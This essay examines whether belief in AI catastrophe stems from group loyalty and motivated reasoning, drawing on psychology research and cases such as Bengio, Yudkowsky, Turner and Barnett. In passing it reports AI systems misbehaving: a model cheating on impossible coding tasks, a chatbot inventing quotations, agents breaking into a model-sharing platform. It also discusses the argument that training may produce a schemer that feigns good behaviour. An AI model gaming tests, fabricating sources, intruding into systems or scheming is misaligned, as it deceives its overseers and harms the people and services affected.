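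A belief that everyone shares can't show whose side you are on. A football fan who says his team is good when it is top of the league sounds like any other spectator, but if he says so when it is bottom, people laugh at him and the other fans know he is one of them. So the more ridiculous a belief looks to outsiders, the better it can signal loyalty.

If AI pessimism is a signal of loyalty, it should have become a weaker one. Most Americans now think AI is developing too quickly, so mild concern no longer distinguishes anybody. People who want to prove their loyalty would need to make a stronger claim, such as that the chance of extinction is 95%. The theory therefore predicts that pessimists' estimates will rise as worry about AI becomes more common. But a rise would be weak evidence for the theory, because AI has also improved very fast, which might have led people with no interest in loyalty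 to raise their estimates too.

We also don't know which beliefs the other members reward. Cegłowski thinks they admire outlandish ones. But many people who worry about AI also take pride in careful forecasting, and in some of their circles, someone who announces a 99% chance of doom may look careless next to someone who says 12% and explains the estimate. Williams's theory applies to both kinds of group, so we can't use it to predict which way a group will push its members until we know which beliefs they reward.

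### Skin cream and handguns

The psychological evidence that loyalty affects how people read data comes largely from Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale. He proposed that people judge evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their group, which he calls identity-protective cognition. This can be sensible for each person, even if it is bad for everyone together. Someone could lose friends by holding an opinion the group rejects, but as Caplan pointed out, one person's opinion will hardly affect policy.

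Kahan and three colleagues tested this on 1,111 American adults in "Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government." Some participants saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 |

The cream looks good at a glance, because the biggest number in the table is the 223 patients who used it and improved. But they were only 75% of the 298 who used it, while 84% of those who didn't use it improved (107 out of 128), so the cream seems to have made things worse. Other participants saw the same table with the column headings switched, so that the cream worked. People who were good with numbers were better at working out whether the cream helped.

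Other participants saw the same figures with different labels. The rows were cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public, and the columns showed whether crime had gone down or up. People now tended to get the answer right when it suited their politics and wrong when it didn't. This gap was widest among those who were best with numbers. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that these people did the hard arithmetic only when the obvious answer was unwelcome.

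Later research has not supported this part of the finding. If it were right, it would be bad news for AI pessimists, many of whom are very good with numbers, and it would support Cegłowski's suggestion that superintelligence is an idea that eats smart people. In 2021 Emil Persson and colleagues published a large replication with criteria they had fixed in advance. People did lean toward answers that suited their politics, but the study found no good evidence that those who were better with numbers leaned further. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand looked for the same pattern in a large sample chosen to represent the American public, and published their result in 2023 under the title "No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning."

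Tappin and Rand, with Gordon Pennycook, have also questioned how much experiments like Kahan's can show. Liberals and conservatives differ in what they already believe about guns as well as in their loyalties. Someone with good reason to expect a handgun ban to reduce crime can reasonably double-check a table that suggests otherwise. Likewise, a pessimist who spends an hour looking for flaws in a reassuring paper about AI and five minutes on an alarming one may be acting out of loyalty, but she would do the same if she thought the reassuring paper was more likely to be wrong.

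People tend to read data in a way that suits their side, though it isn't clear how much of this comes from wanting to keep their friends. Intelligence doesn't seem to protect them from this bias, but critics have little basis for saying that intelligence makes AI pessimists more biased than other people.

### Pressure inside the AI safety community

All of this is about groups in general. The people who work on AI risk form a loose community, centered on the San Francisco Bay Area and overlapping heavily with LessWrong and with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In a January 2023 essay, Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, described the pressure he felt in this community. He thought AI risk was important and put the chance of doom at about 10%, but he was troubled by how many people around him gave figures such as 80% by 2070.

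One of Sempere's examples concerns a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, a method that tends to produce lower figures. Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that the method is biased. Sempere thought that Soares might be right and that both views deserved some weight, but he felt that his social circle expected him to accept Soares's argument and move on.

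He also noticed that people who moved to the Bay Area often became more worried about AI, and took this as a sign of social pressure. He writes that isolating people from their normal lives makes them more likely to adopt all sorts of ideas, "not just true ones." He had seen this at ESPR, a rationality camp for young people that CFAR organized until 2019. He quotes a CFAR founder who had since left as saying that a usually hidden aim of its workshops was to make people scared about AI "in a very particular way" and perhaps recruit them for projects like MIRI's.

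This testimony deserves weight because Sempere knew the community well and shared some of its concerns. But people who move to the Bay Area also meet researchers who build AI, and might become more worried because of what they learn. Sempere acknowledges that his essay is largely a reaction to ideas he absorbed between 2016 and 2019, and that putting his unease into words might have led him to rationalize it. He also reports an ESPR instructor's view that the camp has since tried to fix these problems. He wrote before the release of GPT-4, and some of his doubts about how soon AI would become powerful now seem less justified.

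His strongest argument, which doesn't depend on pressure, is that a small, clever community has spent years looking for reasons to think AI will be catastrophic, while no community has put as much effort into looking for reasons to think it won't. Suppose equally good arguments exist on both sides, but 40 people look for alarming ones and 5 for reassuring ones, and each person finds one. A fair-minded newcomer will hear 40 arguments for pessimism and 5 against, and will probably become a pessimist even if neither she nor anyone else has a motive to be one.

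One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compares the debate over AI risk to Christian apologetics. Far more people spend their careers defending Christianity than attacking it, so a visitor to the debate will find the defenders better prepared. Similarly, someone who hears the case for AI risk and thinks it is nonsense will usually go and do something else, so the best case for skepticism may never get written. The forecaster points out that this doesn't make the pessimists wrong, since defenders of evolution were also better prepared than creationists.

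Labels may add to the pressure. Some members of the community dislike the word "doomer" because it turns a forecast into an identity. A person who says "I think there's a 60% chance of catastrophe" can say 40% next month without embarrassment, but if her friends and enemies know her as a doomer, the same change looks like leaving a team. For similar reasons, some pessimists objected when a few researchers who expected AI to go well began to call themselves AI optimists. They feared that the disagreement would harden into two tribes. Others found this objection somewhat hypocritical, since the community was already openly pessimistic.

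### Evidence against the pressure

Members' forecasts vary widely. In a 2019 interview, the safety researcher Rohin Shah gave about a 90% chance that AI would be safe even without extra effort to make it so. Paul Christiano, who had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, wrote in December 2022 that the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe was around 10% to 20%. A few months later the blogger Scott Alexander, one of the community's best-known writers, gave roughly 33%. Sempere had recently met someone at a party who said 96%. One regular participant in effective altruist debates puts the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at about one in a million, similar to his chance of being killed by lightning.

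Shah, Christiano and Alexander gave their estimates in public, and all three remained highly respected. This would be hard to explain if members had to give a high number to keep their standing. Leading members' estimates range from 10% to 96%, so the group does not seem very strict about what its members believe.

But pressure can set a minimum without making everybody agree. Most of the "low" estimates here are high enough to justify spending a career on AI risk, as Shah and Christiano have done. Sempere's fellow forecaster says that if Shah counts as a skeptic, the discussion must be far from what most educated people think. A member who came to believe the risk was 0.1% would have much more to lose, since his work might no longer seem worth doing. The range of forecasts is therefore good evidence that members can safely say 10%, but not that they can safely say almost zero.

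Skeptics within effective altruism disagree about how strong the pressure to take AI risk seriously is. One thinks the pressure is massive, and that people who secretly consider the risk nonsense hide behind diplomatic phrases. Another, who leans skeptical, says he has felt nothing so strong. He says people have mostly ignored his arguments, which he finds unfortunate, but they haven't treated him unfairly or tried to silence him. A third participant replied that his overall estimate of the risk was close to the community's average, so he might not be the person to ask.

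Members also face pressure in the other direction, as Ivanov did when he talked to strangers about his timelines. The same person may exaggerate her worry at a party in Berkeley and play it down with her parents, in which case we can't tell from either conversation what she thinks.

### When the moderates leave

Eliezer Yudkowsky described another way for a group to become more extreme in a 2007 essay, "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs." To explain why cults sometimes seem more fanatical after a prophecy fails, he suggested that the members with the most doubts leave after the shock, so the average belief of those who remain is stronger. He compared this to cooling a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest.

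Imagine five friends who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Their average is 50%. Anyone whose estimate is at least 30 points below the average feels out of place and leaves the group. The friend who says 10% leaves, and the average rises to 60%. The friend who says 30% is now 30 points below the average, so he leaves too. The average is now 70%, although nobody has changed their mind.

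A newcomer to the group would also never hear from the two people with the most doubts. That could start to change minds, as in Sempere's argument about which reasons people hear. Yudkowsky concluded from this that groups should go out of their way to tolerate dissenters. He was warning his readers about the problem years before most people had heard of AI risk, though knowing about a bias doesn't guarantee that people will avoid it.

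The result depends on who feels uncomfortable enough to leave. If the friend who says 90% also left because he found the others complacent, the average would fall back. Extreme pessimists do have reasons to leave. Some despair, and some fall out with colleagues who take jobs at AI companies. Since the story in *When Prophecy Fails* is largely untrue, the fanaticism that Yudkowsky tried to explain may also be rarer than he thought.

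### What data would settle it?

The most direct test would be to follow members who publicly changed their forecasts by a large amount. A researcher could ask outsiders to grade these members' reasons without knowing which way they had moved, then track their invitations, grants and readers over the next two years. If people who became less worried lost more standing than people who became more worried for equally good reasons, the community would be punishing members for doubting the danger.

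Daniel Kokotajlo's case is mildly encouraging, because people were still eager to hear from him the year after he lengthened his timelines. But he had shortened them again by then, and he was already famous. Expecting superhuman AI later also doesn't mean thinking catastrophe is less likely. A graduate student who depends on a safety grant would be a better test.

An anonymous survey could show whether members tell their colleagues a higher number than they privately believe, or tell journalists a lower one. But it would miss the kind of influence Williams describes, because someone who has sincerely come to agree with her friends will give the same answer in private.

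To detect that, we would need to compare similar people who ended up among different peers by chance. The United States has long used a lottery to choose among many of the foreign workers whose employers request visas for them, including some with offers from the Bay Area. If the winners who moved there became much more pessimistic about AI than those who lost and stayed home, Sempere's suspicion about the Bay Area would look stronger. The winners might have learned more about AI there, but then they should also have become better at predicting things we can check within a year, such as how the next models will score on a difficult test. If they became more pessimistic but their other forecasts got no better, the most likely explanation would be the influence of the people around them.

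## Whose pessimism does the reply defend best?

Some AI pessimists reached their view before they had any pessimistic friends to please, and had strong personal reasons to hope it was false. The costly-belief reply defends them better than it defends someone who picked up the view along with a new circle of friends, even if the belief now distresses them both. If a person can foresee that a belief will harm her while she is still making up her mind, she has a reason not to believe it. If the harm only appears later, it can test whether she keeps the belief, but it is little evidence of how she came to it.

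Pessimists fall roughly into three kinds. Converts adopted the view even though it conflicted with their career and self-image. Newcomers took it up while joining a community that already held it. Professionals now depend on it for income and reputation, however they came to it. Some people have been more than one of these.

### Bengio looks the other way

Yoshua Bengio began AI research in 1986 and for most of his career thought of it as a pure pursuit of knowledge. He describes how his view changed in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from August 2023. In 2019 he read a preprint of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the arguments but didn't take in what they meant for him. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and he expected great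 benefits long before then. He was glad that other people studied safety and carried on with his own work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophes.

When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language had won him over. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, though he thought its basic design had probably not changed. This was awkward because he had published arguments that such systems lacked some ingredients of deliberate reasoning. He had also spent over two years on a method that might supply them, so he could imagine how AI would acquire them. He cut his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Then he read more about safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

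To believe this, he had to accept that his life's work might do terrible harm. He told Time that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that "you've been actually building a bomb that's going to kill everyone." In the essay, he says some days he wishes he could brush such thoughts away.

This is the kind of cost the reply depends on, because it made the belief harder for Bengio to accept. To see why that matters, suppose three people initially put the odds against a catastrophe at 16 to 1, and each alarming discovery they make should double the odds that it will happen. One is fair-minded. Another is reluctant and gives each discovery half its proper weight, so he needs two to double his odds. The third is eager, and each discovery quadruples her odds.

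| Person | Discoveries it takes to reach 50% | What those discoveries really justify |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 8 | 94% |
| Fair-minded | 4 | 50% |
| Eager | 2 | 20% |

If Bengio was reluctant to believe in the danger, the evidence that changed his mind was probably stronger than an unbiased person would have needed. But people who change their minds often describe their earlier selves as blind. In 2019 it was reasonable to think that human-level AI was far off, and Bengio may simply have followed the evidence both before and after ChatGPT. He would then still be innocent of wishful thinking, but would deserve no extra credit for overcoming a bias. He might also have gone from reluctant to eager to believe in the danger once he began to dread having missed it.

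A skeptic might also point to Bengio's grandchild, who was 20 months old when he wrote the essay and who he says is very present in his thoughts. A new grandfather has an obvious reason to dread overlooking a threat to the future. But this probably doesn't fully explain his pessimism, because the child was nearly a year old when ChatGPT came out, and Bengio was still not especially worried then.

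Bengio has also gained from his change of mind. He testified before the US Senate in 2023. Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* that he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer AI, in June 2025. Canada's Public Policy Forum honored him at its 2026 awards dinner, and Hampson, in *Yoshua Bengio*, introduces him there as someone with a blueprint for AI that won't harm people. So a famous convert can lose one flattering picture of himself and acquire another. But Bengio had already won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and didn't need to warn about AI to become famous. These rewards also came after he changed his mind. He could have foreseen some of them, but they explain why he might stay worried better than they explain why he became worried.

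Bengio writes that "cognitive biases are most likely still involved in my own thinking," and he doesn't offer his distress as proof that he is right. He asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty, and says that anyone who is certain of doom isn't being open-minded.

### Hinton and Yudkowsky

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, left Google in the spring of 2023, a few weeks after Bengio first spoke out. He was 75, so he risked less future income than a young engineer would have. His obstacle to believing AI was dangerous was much the same as Bengio's, since he had spent his life on the technology he now feared. Leaving Google wasn't an obstacle to the belief because, like Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI, he was already worried when he left.

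Bengio told Time that he and Hinton reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other." Agreement between two reluctant witnesses is stronger evidence than the word of one, but they weren't fully independent, because they had watched the same chatbots improve. Bengio also borrows one of the main arguments in his essay from a talk that Hinton gave in Cambridge that May. The argument is that human speech carries only about 39 bits a second, while computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster, so a machine that matched human intelligence would soon surpass it.

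We also hear about Bengio and Hinton partly because they changed their minds. Yann LeCun, who shared their Turing Award, had a similar career to protect and went on dismissing the danger. If a pessimist says that LeCun gave in to the pressure the other two resisted, and explains away every expert who disagrees in the same way, then no expert's opinion could count against pessimism.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a less obvious convert. According to *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, he originally wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligence, and turned against the idea after studying AI more closely. He still thinks that a superintelligence with human values is possible in principle and would be wonderful. It could help people settle around other stars before the sun dies, and he says there is "literally nothing else our species can bet on" for reaching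 the galaxies. So from the start, his pessimism meant giving up a future he badly wanted.

He didn't have to give up his importance, however. Whether he was hastening superintelligence or preventing it, he was working on what he took to be the most important event in history. He has since attracted followers, some of whom took jobs at AI companies to try to make them safer. After two decades as a professional, he now puts the odds of catastrophe at 99.5%. His early enthusiasm is a reason to think he first became worried honestly, but it doesn't support a figure that high.

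### Newcomers

*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* is by someone who read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it came out in 2014 and then took on the community's picture of AI "almost by default." The writer held it for about ten years and doesn't mention finding it hard to accept. That seems typical of newcomers, who have little to lose when they start to believe and often gain friends and a purpose at about the same time.

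Their losses tend to come later. *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI* describes someone who joined effective altruism to save lives, went vegan out of concern for animals, and only afterward came to think that AI mattered more. The writer has become less sure about having children, partly because the risk seems so high, and calls this "tough to swallow." It surely is, but nobody could have weighed that loss before the belief began to tempt them. The writer's sadness about caring less for the original causes is better evidence against wishful thinking, because the writer cared about those causes first. But others in the movement were making the same switch, so the writer probably lost few friends over it.

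A skeptic can say that newcomers believe what their friends believe. Some newcomers can reasonably answer that their friends turned out to be right. Under the forum post *The AI people have been right a lot*, a commenter admits to having thought that AI was "a nothingburger" and that a forecast of human-level AI by 2047 was ludicrously early. The commenter now thinks the safety community was right about how fast AI would improve, and if anything too cautious. It is sensible to trust people more after their predictions come true. But people can be right about how fast AI improves and still be wrong about whether it is dangerous, and the community's record on the danger is much harder to score.

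Joining the community doesn't always make people more extreme, either. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) is by a longtime LessWrong reader who was frightened by one of Yudkowsky's essays in 2022. The writer found it convincing, but it didn't feel real. After getting more involved with effective altruism and AI safety, the writer moved toward a milder view in which AI would disrupt the economy. News that a swarm of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, finally made extinction feel plausible. This is one person's account, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the community had talked the writer into pessimism.

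### Professionals

Whatever a professional gave up to enter the field, she now has more to lose by changing her mind than by staying pessimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, makes a similar point about his own field in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, a post from late 2025. "People working on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger," he writes, because it protects their jobs and sense of importance.

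He also uses this suspicion well when he discusses a safety organization's research on jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules). He argues that we can trust its fairly undramatic results because we would hardly expect safety researchers to be biased against finding problems. By the same logic, we should take particular notice when a professional pessimist reports that something is safer than she feared, or when an AI company reports that its own product is dangerous.

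Professionals can have reasons to sound *less* worried too. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that social pressure may have kept down Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe and had a similar effect on the forecasts of another researcher, Ajeya Cotra. Both later revised their numbers in the direction the general mood had moved. The commenter is accusing them only of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of dishonesty. A simpler explanation is that AI was improving quickly in those years, and Cotra herself attributed her changes largely to further thought and discussion. Still, a professional's need for respectability can work against her need for a large problem, and we can't tell from the outside which is stronger.

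The reply is therefore weakest for professionals, even though some of them have sacrificed more than anyone else. That is no reason to ignore them, since they have usually read far more than the rest of us about how AI could go wrong. But we have to judge them by their arguments and their record rather than their sacrifices.

### "It would be a huge relief if I'm wrong"

Pessimists of all three kinds say that they would love to be wrong, as Bengio does in his FAQ. A writer called Violet Hour pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that this can mean two things. Suppose a meteorologist says there is a 90% chance that a hurricane will hit her town. If it turns away at the last moment, she is delighted that her house is still standing, and 90% was a reasonable figure given what she knew. If a colleague instead shows her that she misread the charts and there was never much danger, her house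 is just as safe, but she may not enjoy learning that she made a mistake.

In the same way, an AI pessimist can sincerely want there to be no catastrophe, and can even want her forecast to fail if it was reasonable at the time, without wanting to learn that her reasoning was poor. Violet Hour thinks learning this is especially painful for people who pride themselves on thinking carefully, or on belonging to a community that does. They may also have to accept that their projects were less worthwhile than they thought. A commenter adds that some people who talk of relief have tied their identity, reputation or career to pessimism. The commenter guesses that such people might consciously prefer good news while their unconscious bias "clearly" runs the other way.

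Neither writer offers evidence beyond experience, and Violet Hour, whose rough calculation elsewhere on the same page puts the chance of extinction from transformative AI at about 6%, isn't claiming that pessimists reason worse than optimists. The distinction still exposes a gap in the reply. A pessimist's hope that everyone will live is good evidence against ordinary wishful thinking, but it doesn't show that she would welcome a flaw in her argument, which is what a critic usually offers.

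Admitting a mistake is embarrassing for optimists too, and they would also have the catastrophe to dread. Some admit their mistakes anyway. In *Rethinking AI*, Sarah Constantin, who had been skeptical of AI doom, reviewed her earlier reasoning and wrote, "I seriously underrated the AI industry."

### Pessimists who cheered up

If Violet Hour is right, pessimists should find it easier to become optimistic when they don't have to call their old reasoning foolish. Bengio is a good example. In 2023 he told Time that the situation "looks desperate for humanity." Goldman's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (2026) reported that by January 2026 his own new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin." The research aims to build an AI that makes honest predictions about the world and has no goals of its own. That July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden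 Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical framework for such an AI. An interview by Wiblin, shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, presented his new optimism favorably.

This shows Bengio wasn't attached to despair. But the good news was about as comfortable for him as it could have been, because it left his earlier alarm looking justified and made him the one with the solution.

Garriga-Alonso argues that the classic fears about AI made sense in theory, but that today's models are "really nice and somewhat naive" and that developers keep getting better at making them do what they want. Readers objected strongly. One said that the models lied to him every day, and that ChatGPT had invented quotations from a PDF. Another pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had cheated on 35% of impossible coding tasks even when instructed not to. Garriga-Alonso downloaded the PDF and tried the same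 request. ChatGPT gave him a very short quotation that was in the document, but then said it couldn't read the file, so he concluded that it had produced the quotation from memory. He called this "a bit of an update" and thanked his critics several times.

Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, had written two papers proving that, under certain assumptions, AI systems would tend to seek power. In a 2024 memo, he concluded that much of his field rested on confused ideas and that he had "personally misdirected thousands of hours" on those theorems. He criticized, among others, the argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well only to gain power later. According to this argument, an AI with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to scheme, while a well-behaved one needs fairly specific goals, so there are more possible schemers and training is more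 likely to find one.

Turner and his colleagues answer that the same reasoning would prove that AI can't learn arithmetic. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers below 10,000. Researchers trained a network on only 992 of these sums. Almost every rule that fits those 992 gets nearly all the others wrong, so by counting we would expect the network to fail on new sums, but it learned to add. Turner claims only that the counting argument is no evidence for scheming, not that scheming is impossible. He says he became more optimistic once he stopped relying on such arguments.

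The memo drew mixed replies on LessWrong, where it appeared as *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. One reader thanked Turner for a "public service." Another agreed that the kind of training he discussed probably wouldn't produce a schemer, but put the chance at about 5% instead of 0.1%. Several said he had refuted a version of the argument that its supporters don't use, and one mocked him for ignoring AI systems that plan ahead. When a reader asked about training an AI by trial and error for a very long time, until it could pursue goals in all sorts of situations, Turner agreed that this could be "a very bad idea." Companies have since relied much more on trial-and-error training, so his reassurance applies to less of AI now than it did in 2024.

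Turner publicly admitted to bad reasoning in his own best-known work, which counts against the idea that professionals can't do so. He even joked, "I'm kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments." But he didn't have to leave the field, because he still worried about misuse and about companies handing too many decisions to AI, and he could work on those problems. He also traced many of the mistakes to Bostrom and other early writers, which may have made them easier to admit. His case may not be typical either, since we only hear from people who could bear to write such a post.

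The most damaging confession comes from someone with less to lose. In *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a mathematician and computer scientist whom the commenters call Beth says that she already had money, fun and respect. "The only thing left for me to desire is cosmic significance," she writes, and saving the universe from AI would have given her that. She had considered a career in AI safety but hadn't started one. Readers welcomed the post and asked for her arguments about AI itself.

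Beth's account is direct evidence that the wish to matter made at least one person pessimistic about AI. But recognizing that motive didn't make her a good forecaster. She went on to suggest that the chance of AI safety work being effective is below 10⁻⁵⁰, which is less likely than winning a one-in-ten-million lottery seven times in a row. She called her argument for this figure a very rough draft. Nobody knows enough about the future of AI to be that sure, and she may have overcorrected.

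People who act on their optimism seem to be treated more harshly. In April 2024 Matthew Barnett, a researcher, posted a list of reasons for being more hopeful about AI than most effective altruists. A copy of his posts shows a score of +134, and one reader who disagreed with much of it thanked him for keeping such views in the discussion. He later co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* he reports that someone he considers a prominent member of the movement then called him a "sellout and traitor." Other members disputed how prominent this critic was. Barnett isn't a clear case of a former pessimist, since he says people exaggerate how much his views have changed. The startup also gives him a financial reason to be optimistic, so his critics can now make the same accusation against him that Andrew Ng makes against alarmists.

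The blogger behind Deep Dish had almost nothing at stake either way. He read *Superintelligence* in about 2016, became a self-described doomer, and decided he could personally do little about it. In 2025 he announced that he had changed his mind, because he no longer thought language models would lead to AI with goals of its own, or that a superior mind would be beyond human understanding. He was embarrassed by most of his fellow skeptics, who he thought were psychoanalyzing pessimists instead of answering them. Hundreds of people responded. In *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* he calls the criticisms mostly very good, concedes that part of his argument was confused, and says he has probably moved slightly back toward the pessimists. His claim that AI agents struggled with simple errands is now badly out of date.

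The reply does little to defend someone like him, since he never gave up much to be a pessimist. But he changed his mind in both directions within a short time and told his readers why, which is hard to explain if he was protecting a job, a reputation or a circle of friends. If we are worried that motives distort people's views of AI, we may have more reason to trust someone with no stake in the answer than someone who has given up a great deal.
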